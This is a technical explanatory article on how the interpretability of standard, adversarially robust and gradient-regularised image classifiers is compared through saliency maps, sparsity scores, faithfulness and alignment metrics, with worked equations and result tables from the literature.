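# Comparing the interpretability of standard, adversarially robust and regularised networks: how explanation quality is measured

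## What is compared, and what does a saliency map show?

A saliency map shows how much each part of an image matters to a neural network's classification of it. Researchers use these maps to check what a network has learned, such as whether it recognises a cow by the animal or by the grass around it. From 2017 onwards, several groups noticed that the maps look different depending on how the network was trained. The simplest kind of map looks like visual noise for an ordinary network, but often follows the edges of the object for a network trained to resist adversarial attacks (small changes to an image, chosen to make a network misclassify it). Penalising the network's gradients during training can have a similar effect.

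Whether the networks with tidier maps are more interpretable depends on how one measures the quality of an explanation. Researchers designed many of the existing measures to choose among explanation methods for one network, not to compare networks.

### How attribution methods work

An image classifier takes in pixel values $x$ and computes one raw score for each class $c$, the logit $z_c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

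$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The class with the largest logit is the prediction, and its probability is the network's confidence.

An attribution method gives each input feature a score for its part in a prediction, and a saliency map displays those scores as an image. The oldest method comes from linear models. If $y = \theta_0 + \theta_1 x_1 + \ldots + \theta_N x_N$, the derivative of $y$ with respect to $x_i$ is the coefficient $\theta_i$, which measures how much that feature counts. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, describe the plain-gradient saliency map as the same idea applied to a network. The map shows the absolute value of the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. Because a network is not linear, this input gradient only describes how the score responds to very small changes to that particular image.

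The class score can be either the logit or the probability, and the choice matters. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

As $p_c$ approaches 1, the two terms in the bracket cancel. A very confident network can therefore have a tiny probability gradient where its logits change steeply.

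Gradients have another weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the map gives no credit to the only input there is. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, picks a neutral baseline $x'$ (for images, usually a black picture) and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

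$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with the baseline at 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient of one half by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in output. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

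Grad-CAM works on the activations inside the network instead of on pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, or feature maps, and each grid $A^k$ records where in the image some visual pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the logit over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get a weight for it, then add up the weighted grids and keep only the positive part:

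$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For the VGG network, Grad-CAM produces a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which is then stretched over the whole picture. Grad-CAM maps are smooth because the grid is too coarse to show pixel-level noise, however erratic the network.

Perturbation-based methods need no access to the inside of the network: they change the image and record what happens to the output. RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced, multiplies the image $I$ by thousands of random masks $M_i$ and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability $f$ that the network still gives to the class:

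$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a pixel and $N$ is the number of masks. Pixels that tend to be visible when the probability is high get high scores. Petsiuk and colleagues drew masks on a 7 by 7 grid, enlarged them to 224 by 224 pixels, and used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another.

LIME divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random subsets of them, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the network's responses. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin define the explanation as the $g$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g)$. The first term measures how poorly $g$ imitates the network $f$, with $\pi_x$ giving more weight to altered images that are closer to the original. The second term, $\Omega$, penalises complexity, in practice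 by capping the number of patches that $g$ may use.

These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that each method depends on choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline or the kind of perturbation. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. So a network has no single saliency map, and a result about networks that was found using plain gradients may not hold for Grad-CAM.

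### Three ways to train the network

Standard training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small on unaltered data:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

The loss $L$ is usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class $y$ a low probability.

Adversarial training puts an attacker inside this formula. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the objective as

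$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes to the image. The inner maximum has no exact solution for a deep network, so they approximate it by projected gradient descent. Starting from the image or a random point near it, the procedure computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back into the allowed set if it has strayed outside:

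$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

After several such steps, training updates the network on the altered image.

The size of $\mathcal{S}$ is the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, which is hard to interpret without knowing the norm used. An $L_\infty$ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately, while an $L_2$ budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) used an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and an $L_2$ budget of 0.314, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The $L_\infty$ budget lets the attacker shift every value in the picture by up to 4 of its 255 brightness steps. The $L_2$ budget lets the attacker shift a single value by up to 80 steps if all the others stay the same. Two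 networks that are both called "robust" may therefore have been trained rather differently.

A regularised network minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty. The example that matters most here is the Jacobian penalty, which *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) put forward as a defence against attacks. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of all derivatives $\partial z_c/\partial x_i$, one row for each class and one column for each input value. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, add the sum of its squared entries to the loss, averaged over each batch $\mathcal{B}$ of training images:

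$$L_{\text{joint}} = L + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}}\sum_{i,c}\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Calculating all the rows takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. Estimating the sum from a random combination of the rows reduces this, and training on handwritten digits then took only about 1.3 times as much computation as usual.

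Each row of $J$ is the plain-gradient saliency map for one class, before absolute values are taken. A Jacobian penalty therefore acts during training on the same values that a gradient map displays. Adversarial training affects them less directly, through the loss on altered images.

### How the question arose

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on three datasets of digits and letters with a penalty on the gradient of the loss, an idea that dates from 1992. They showed the input gradients of these networks beside those of ordinary and adversarially trained ones. They wrote that the penalised networks had smoother maps that made more intuitive sense, but that they "cannot make any quantitative claims". In their pictures, adversarial training improved the maps only slightly.

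Tsipras and colleagues reported a much larger effect of adversarial training the following year. On digits, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, the loss gradients of their robust networks lined up with edges and other features that people notice, with only scaling and clipping for display. The gradients of standard networks showed no coherent pattern. The two papers used different attacks in training, which may explain the disagreement. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained against a single gradient step and mixed in unaltered images, whereas Tsipras and colleagues used projected gradient descent. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, then found a related effect without adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by pooling its predictions on many noisy copies of an image. When they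 changed an image step by step to raise a class score, it came to look like that class, as it does with adversarially trained networks.

At this stage, the evidence that robust networks tend to be interpretable consisted of pictures. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) described it as "mostly" qualitative in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. Later, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) used a standard measure of perceptual similarity to compare input gradients with the direction in which an image would become more typical of natural images. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell, so more robustness does not always make gradients look better. There are several competing explanations for why the maps get cleaner.

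### Faithful or merely plausible

A clean map is plausible, meaning that it looks to people like a good reason for the prediction. This is different from being faithful, which means accurately reflecting what the network uses. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies a picture as a car partly because of the road. A faithful map would highlight the road, and would therefore score lower on a test that compares the map with a box drawn around the car.

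An explanation that seems implausible to people can also be useful, because it can correctly describe what a model relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

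Several popular methods smooth noisy gradients to make them readable, but Ross and Doshi-Velez object that this may hide a real sensitivity to background pixels. Attackers exploit that sensitivity. On this view, a standard network's noisy map could accurately describe a function with noisy gradients, and a robust network's cleaner map would be no more faithful, since it describes a different function.

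Going beyond visual inspection requires definitions of explanation quality. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) proposes three criteria, each a function of a network $f$, an attribution method $g$ and an input $x$.

*Low sensitivity* means that similar inputs with the same prediction should have similar explanations. The maximum sensitivity is the largest distance $D$ between the explanation of $x$ and that of any neighbour $z$ within a radius $r$ that gets the same prediction:

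$$\mu_M = \max_{z \in \mathcal{N}_r} D\big(g(f,x),\, g(f,z)\big)$$

Low sensitivity is what other authors call stability.

*High faithfulness* means that the scores predict what happens when features disappear. Pick a random set $S$ of features, replace them with baseline values, and record the fall in the output. Repeat for many sets of the same size. Faithfulness is the correlation between those falls and the summed scores of the removed features:

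$$\mu_F = \operatorname*{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i\in S} g(f,x)_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{[x_S = \bar{x}_S]})\Big)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the baseline, and researchers don't agree on how to choose it. Some advocate black, others the average training image or values filled in by a generative model.

*Low complexity* means that the explanation concentrates on few features. Divide each absolute score by the total of all absolute scores to get a share $P(i)$, and take the entropy of the shares:

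$$\mu_C = -\sum_{i} P(i)\ln P(i)$$

Complexity ranges from 0, for a map with all its weight on one pixel, to $\ln d$, for a map that spreads its weight evenly over $d$ pixels. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) points out that preferring a low value assumes sparser maps take readers less mental effort.

None of these numbers means much alone. A method that returned the same map for every image would have a perfect sensitivity score, and a method that always picked one arbitrary pixel would have a perfect complexity score. Only the faithfulness criterion checks the map against the network. The terms are also inconsistent. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found papers that use the same word for different quantities, or different words for the same quantity. For example, Bhatt and colleagues treat "sensitivity"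 as a fault, while Sundararajan and colleagues use the word for the requirement that a method give a non-zero score to a feature that changes the output.

### Ranking methods and ranking networks

Bhatt and colleagues wrote their criteria to help practitioners choose among attribution methods. In that use, the network $f$ stays fixed and the attribution method $g$ varies. If Integrated Gradients scores higher than Grad-CAM on the same network and images, the difference must come from the methods or from how the test treats them.

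Comparing a standard network with a robust one reverses this, because $g$ stays fixed and $f$ varies. The score can then change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanation. Suppose someone doubles all of a network's logits. Its predictions and accuracy stay the same, and for any image its logit gradient ranks the pixels in the same order. But the gradients are twice as large, so the maximum sensitivity, measured as a Euclidean distance between raw gradient maps, also doubles. By this criterion the explanations are twice as bad, though nobody reading the maps could tell them apart. The network's confidence also rises, which shifts every metric that uses probabilities. Complexity and faithfulness don't change, because the shares and the correlation cancel the factor of two (provided the output in the faithfulness test is the logit).

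Real training methods change gradient size by far more than a factor of two. On handwritten digits, Hoffman and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) at 32.9 for a network without regularisation and 1.1 for one with their penalty. The two networks had nearly equal accuracy, at 98.9% and 99.0%. Even weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that many people would count as part of standard training, reduced the Jacobian's size to 4.6.

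The networks also differ in confidence and accuracy. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that their gradient-penalised networks kept small but non-zero probabilities for the classes they did not predict, and that the size of the input gradients differed widely between defences. Tsipras and colleagues found that, with the full training set, accuracy on unaltered images fell as the perturbation budget grew. Because a robust network then gets more images wrong, the experimenter has to decide whether to explain the predicted class or the true one, and whether to score each network on all images or only on those it classifies correctly.

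The effect appears in published scores even when both networks had ordinary training. Petsiuk and colleagues used two metrics to test four methods on ResNet50 and VGG16, two widely used image classifiers. The deletion score is the area under the curve of class probability as the highest-scored pixels are removed, so lower is better. The insertion score is the area under the corresponding curve as those pixels are added to a blurred image, so higher is better.

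| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.727 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.101 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.662 | 0.592 |

The metrics were designed to rank methods, and they give the same order in all four columns. But they rank the two networks in opposite orders. With every method, VGG16 scores better on deletion and ResNet50 scores better on insertion. Petsiuk and colleagues remark that the values are better for ResNet50, the more accurate classifier, but that is true only of insertion. The rankings probably differ because of the networks' confidence. The deletion curve starts at the probability for the intact image and the insertion curve ends there, so a network that gives higher probabilities throughout gets larger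 areas under both curves. This improves its insertion score but worsens its deletion score, where lower is better.

Some of the variation can reflect real differences between the networks. If one network bases its decisions on a few pixels and another on thousands, faithful maps of the two should differ in complexity. Sarpong and Commey use "interpretability" only for a property of this sort, the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure. They treat attribution as the narrower task of dividing one prediction among the input features. Real differences between networks are hard to separate from a change of scale. Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on empirical tests for a related reason. They could not devise one that distinguished errors in the attribution method from errors in the network, or either of those from the side effects of altering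 the image.

Using a method that handles every network alike partly solves this problem. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a control because it needs no gradients or internal activations. If a method tailored to an architecture is more faithful than RISE on that architecture, the paper attributes the gain to the fit between the two. If RISE does as well or better, the tailored method adds no faithfulness. This control helps with differences that come from the method, but it does not remove differences in confidence, since RISE weights its masks by the softmax probability of the network under test.

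## Why do adversarially trained networks give sparser saliency maps?

The best-developed explanation for the sparser maps is that adversarial training with an $L_\infty$ budget is approximately the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the $L_1$ norm of the input gradient. Statisticians have long used $L_1$ penalties to make solutions sparse.

### What the worst perturbation does to the loss

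Let $g = \nabla_x L$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For a small change $\delta$ to the image,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

With an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the attacker can set each $\delta_i$ anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. The most damaging choice is $+\varepsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and $-\varepsilon$ where it is negative, so each pixel adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to the loss:

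$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i| = L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

Training on attacked images therefore minimises the ordinary loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the $L_1$ norm of the gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state the general rule in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*: an attack limited in one norm raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of $L_\infty$ is $L_1$, while $L_2$ is its own dual, so training against attacks limited in $L_2$ penalises the gradient's $L_2$ norm instead.

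A linear classifier with two pixels illustrates the difference between the two penalties. Suppose that pixel A differs by 1.0 between the classes and pixel B by 0.8, and that the scores of the two classes must differ by 1. The weights must then satisfy $w_A + 0.8\,w_B = 1$. Using A alone gives an $L_1$ norm of 1, using B alone gives 1.25, and mixtures fall in between, so the $L_1$ penalty selects A and drops B. The $L_2$ norm is smallest at $w_A = 0.61$ and $w_B = 0.49$, where it is 0.78, compared with 1 for A alone, so an $L_2$ penalty keeps both pixels.

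For linear regression the relation is exact. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that the adversarial objective for coefficients $\beta$ equals

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(|y_i - x_i^\top\beta| + \varepsilon\,\|\beta\|_*\big)^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. They fitted models to the records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables each. Under $L_\infty$ adversarial training the coefficients were almost indistinguishable from those of the Lasso, the standard method for sparse regression, which adds an $L_1$ penalty to the squared error. With $L_2$ attacks they resembled ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients but rarely removes any.

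Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, work out which features lose their weight in a one-layer classifier with labels $y = \pm 1$. They define the strength of a feature as $a_i = \mathbb{E}[y\,x_i]$, after shifting the feature so that its two class averages lie symmetrically around zero. The attack shifts every feature with a non-zero weight by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. If a feature's strength is below $\varepsilon$, this shift outweighs the feature's average contribution to correct classification, and an average training step moves its weight towards zero, faster the larger the shortfall. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weight of a feature of strength 0.05 shrinks to zero, while a feature of strength 0.5 can keep a substantial weight. The proof requires a feature, or a group of features, that is independent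 of all the others once the label is known, a condition that pixels in a photograph rarely meet.

The argument is less exact for deep networks. The approximation holds when the budget $\varepsilon$ is small, and its error can grow with $\varepsilon^2$. The penalty also acts on the gradient of the loss, whereas a saliency map usually shows the gradient of a class score. This difference matters little if the score is the probability of the true class, because the gradient of the cross-entropy $-\ln p_y$ is $-\nabla p_y / p_y$, which is proportional to $\nabla p_y$. It matters more if the score is the logit, because high confidence shrinks the gradients of the loss and the probability but not necessarily that of the logit. A network could also reduce the penalty by shrinking all its gradients equally, which would not make them sparser.

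The approximation has some experimental support. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions of the damage from attacks closely matched the measured damage, and that a plain gradient penalty also protected networks against multi-step attacks. But when Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, added the penalty directly to the loss instead of training on attacked images, the saliency maps stayed unstructured. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising such a penalty. Training on two objectives that are nearly equal in theory can evidently produce quite different networks.

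### A proof for two-layer networks

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, carry the argument from linear models to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes. They analyse the objective

$$\hat{R}_n(f) + \varepsilon\,\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}_\varepsilon(f) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{j}\big(a_j^2 + \|w_j\|_2^2\big)$$

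The first term is the average loss on $n$ training examples. The second, a form of total variation, is how far an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can push the output towards the wrong class, averaged over the examples and divided by $\varepsilon$. The third is weight decay on the incoming weights $w_j$ and outgoing weight $a_j$ of each hidden unit.

The theorem describes a limit. The numbers of examples and hidden units grow without bound, while $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero slowly enough and their ratio $\lambda/\varepsilon$ settles at a positive constant $\alpha$. One permitted schedule has as many hidden units as examples and sets $\varepsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$. Any sequence of networks that minimise the objective then has a subsequence that converges to a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, the limit minimises

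$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \,d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

when the attacks are $L_\infty$. The integral is the average $L_1$ norm of the input gradient over the data distribution $\mu$. The quantity $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$, called the Barron semi-norm, is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which an infinitely wide network could compute $f$. So when many classifiers are equally accurate, this kind of training selects one with small gradients in the $L_1$ sense.

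A two-dimensional example by Lunk and colleagues illustrates the selection. In the central square of their data, both labels are equally likely at every point, so all decision boundaries there have the same accuracy. Standard training produced a jagged boundary that followed random variation in the training sample. With $L_\infty$ attacks, parts of the boundary ran parallel to the axes, so the gradient there had only one large component. With $L_2$ attacks, the boundary was also short and simple but ran roughly diagonally, so both components of the gradient stayed large.

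The theorem has demanding assumptions. The loss must change at a bounded rate, as cross-entropy does. Training must find a minimum of the objective or come very close to one. The data must have a continuous density that is positive everywhere in the domain, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that image datasets do not fill the space of possible pictures. The objective matches standard adversarial training only for special loss functions, which do not include cross-entropy. The theorem does not cover deep networks or fixed budgets. It also shows that the networks' outputs converge, which does not by itself guarantee that a finite network's gradients are sparse, so their sparsity has to be measured.

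### Three ways to score sparsity

The Gini index, which economists use for the inequality of incomes, is the most common sparsity score in this literature. Take the absolute scores of a map with $N$ pixels and sort them from smallest to largest, $c_{(1)} \le \ldots \le c_{(N)}$. The index is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\|c\|_1}\cdot\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N}$$

If a map of four pixels has all its weight on one, only the last term after sorting is non-zero. Its second factor is $0.5/4 = 0.125$, so the index is $1 - 2 \times 0.125 = 0.75$. If the four pixels have equal scores, each has a share of 0.25. The second factors are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, which add up to 2, so the index is $1 - 2 \times 0.25 \times 2 = 0$. The maximum for $N$ pixels is $1 - 1/N$. Chalasani and colleagues give it as 1, which is very nearly correct for a full-sized image but not for a map of four pixels.

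Hoyer sparsity compares two norms of the map:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{N} - \|c\|_1/\|c\|_2}{\sqrt{N} - 1}$$

It equals 1 when only one pixel is non-zero and 0 when all pixels have equal scores, whatever the size of the map. The third score is the entropy-based complexity of Bhatt and colleagues, where lower values mean sparser maps. Its maximum depends on the number of features, so *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for document-reading models, normalises it before comparing inputs of different sizes.

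| Scores of the four pixels | Gini index | Hoyer sparsity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.39 |

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six requirements, and only the Gini index met them all. One requirement is that multiplying every score by the same number should not change the measure. Another is that placing a second copy of the data beside the first should not change it. The Hoyer score fails this one. When the map with one non-zero pixel is duplicated, its Hoyer sparsity falls from 1.00 to 0.77, while its Gini index stays at 0.75. A further requirement, that adding zeros should raise sparsity, is reasonable in general, but it means that a plain black border can raise a saliency map's score.

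Like the entropy, the Gini index and Hoyer sparsity ignore scale, so a network cannot improve them merely by having smaller gradients.

### How much sparser the maps become

Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several $L_\infty$ budgets, using five random seeds for each, and also examined existing ResNet50 networks for ImageNet. They measured the average $L_1$ norm of the input gradient and the share of gradient components below various thresholds. Adversarial training lowered the norm and raised the share, even at budgets so small that accuracy hardly changed. Neither result establishes sparsity, since uniformly smaller gradients would produce both. Hoyer sparsity, which uniform scaling does not affect, provides stronger evidence because it also rose with the budget on both datasets.

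Their control experiments separate the size of the gradients from their concentration. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with $L_2$ attacks changed the $L_1$ norm of the gradients, but Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same and even fell slightly at larger budgets. Weight decay had almost no effect on Hoyer sparsity. In two-layer networks trained to tell frogs from ships, Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay. It rose to 0.20 with $L_\infty$ adversarial training and to 0.22 with the objective from the theorem. The dual-norm argument predicts this pattern, although 0.20 is still far below the score of a map with only a handful of active pixels. In the ImageNet networks, most gradient components were extremely small, but very few were exactly zero.

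Chalasani and colleagues compared standard training, $L_\infty$ adversarial training, and standard training with an $L_1$ penalty on the weights. They trained convolutional networks on three image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and logistic regression models on two tabular datasets, one describing mushrooms and the other e-mails. For each test example, they computed the Gini index of the absolute Integrated Gradients scores, then averaged it over all test examples. The table shows the gain in this average over standard training, with the loss of accuracy in percentage points in brackets.

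| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial training | Gini gain, $L_1$ penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 (0.8) | 0.004 (0.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 (4.7) | 0.008 (3.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 (0.57) | 0.022 (1.51) |
| Mushroom | 0.06 (2.5) | 0.06 (2.6) |
| Spambase (e-mails) | 0.17 (0.9) | 0.15 (0.1) |

On the two tabular datasets, the weight penalty did about as well as adversarial training. In logistic regression the gradient is proportional to the weights, so sparse weights give sparse attributions. In a deep network the gradient combines weights from many layers, and the weight penalty helped little. Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were similar with DeepSHAP, where adversarial training gave gains of 0.06 and 0.08. DeepSHAP approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors.

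The gains in sparsity are hard to compare across datasets because the networks were trained against perturbations of very different sizes. On MNIST the attacker could shift each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 of 255 brightness steps. On CIFAR-10 the attacker could shift each pixel by only one brightness step, yet the gain was larger. MNIST pictures are mostly black, so a standard network's attributions are already concentrated on few pixels, which leaves less room for improvement.

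### Maps that resemble the image

Sparsity cannot be the whole reason why robust networks' maps look better, since $L_2$ training improves their appearance without raising Hoyer sparsity. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, propose a different quantity, alignment, which measures how closely a map resembles the image. For a classifier that decides between two classes by the sign of a score $\Psi(x)$, it is

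$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|_2}$$

This equals the length of the image vector times the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and its gradient.

For a linear score $\Psi(x) = \langle x, z\rangle$, alignment is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. The gradient is $z$ at every point. To change the prediction, an attacker has to bring the score from $\langle x,z\rangle$ past zero. The most efficient direction is along $z$, where a step of length $t$ changes the score by $t\|z\|_2$. The shortest successful step therefore has length

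$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\|z\|_2} = \alpha(x)$$

For a linear classifier whose score has no constant term, the distance from an image $x$ to the decision boundary equals the alignment between $x$ and the gradient $z$, so a larger distance means a gradient that looks more like the image. Adding a constant term $b$ changes the distance to $|\langle x,z\rangle + b|/\|z\|_2$ but leaves the alignment at $|\langle x,z\rangle|/\|z\|_2$.

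Etmann and colleagues tested how far this holds for regularised networks, which they trained with a penalty on the squared Euclidean length of the loss gradient. They varied the penalty's strength to get 16 networks for MNIST and a series of ResNet50 networks for ImageNet, then attacked 1,000 images per network. On ImageNet, networks with a larger median distance to the boundary also had a larger median alignment. On MNIST, both medians rose together at first, but alignment levelled off at a median distance of about 2.4.

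The relation between alignment and distance to the decision boundary was weaker for individual images than for the networks' medians. Images farther from the boundary had higher alignment within a single MNIST network, but there was no visible correlation within an ImageNet network. This is explained by how far the networks depart from linearity. Each logit of a ReLU network is the sum of $\langle x, \nabla z_c(x)\rangle$ and a contribution from the network's constant terms. On MNIST, the first part accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two leading classes until alignment levelled off, after which its share fell below half. The ImageNet networks became closer to linear as the penalty grew, which strengthened the relation between the medians but did not create one for individual images.

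Another limitation of alignment as a measure of explanation quality is that, for an image of a given brightness, it is highest when the gradient is proportional to the image itself. Such a map would reproduce the picture, background included, without showing which parts matter. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability. In MNIST pictures the black areas have the value zero, so correctly marking the absence of a stroke does not raise a map's alignment.

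### What a higher sparsity score is evidence of

$L_\infty$ adversarial training partly optimises the quantity that sparsity scores measure, so these scores are not a fair way to compare the networks, even if they ignore scale. A higher Gini index for a robust network shows that the training had the effect its objective implies. For one-layer networks, Chalasani and colleagues prove that adding a penalty on changes in the Integrated Gradients explanation to the ordinary loss gives exactly the adversarial loss, so the training objective also contains a version of the stability score.

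A sparsity score also doesn't measure how faithfully a map reflects the network, because anyone can raise the Gini index by setting the map's low values to zero. In an example by Gong and colleagues, sparsifying a standard network's map this way reduced the map's score on a pixel-removal test by more than 82%.

The same paper shows that sparsity and faithfulness can also diverge when the training changes instead of the map. Gong and colleagues trained EfficientNet classifiers on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and scored their gradient maps with the Gini index and DiffROAR. DiffROAR retrains networks on images with the highest-scored or lowest-scored pixels removed. A higher DiffROAR score means the map ranks informative pixels above uninformative ones.

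| Training | Gini index (%) | DiffROAR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.53 | 1.81 | 89.04 |
| $L_\infty$ attacks, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 56.73 | 2.95 | 90.46 |
| $L_\infty$ attacks, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 62.04 | 2.12 | 84.13 |
| $L_\infty$ attacks, $\varepsilon = 0.10$ | 65.53 | 1.97 | 78.85 |
| Attacks on patches, $\varepsilon = 1.00$ | 52.70 | 0.40 | 83.80 |

The smallest budget improved both scores. As the budget grew, the maps kept getting sparser, but DiffROAR fell back almost to the standard network's level. In the last row, where the budget limited the change to each patch of pixels instead of each pixel, the maps were sparser than the standard network's but did much worse on DiffROAR. Ranking these networks by the Gini index alone would put the least accurate one first.

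However, the robust network may really use fewer features, in which case its sparse map would be accurate. The standard network's dense map could also be accurate, because Bhatt and colleagues point out that an explanation can spread its weight over every feature and still be faithful.

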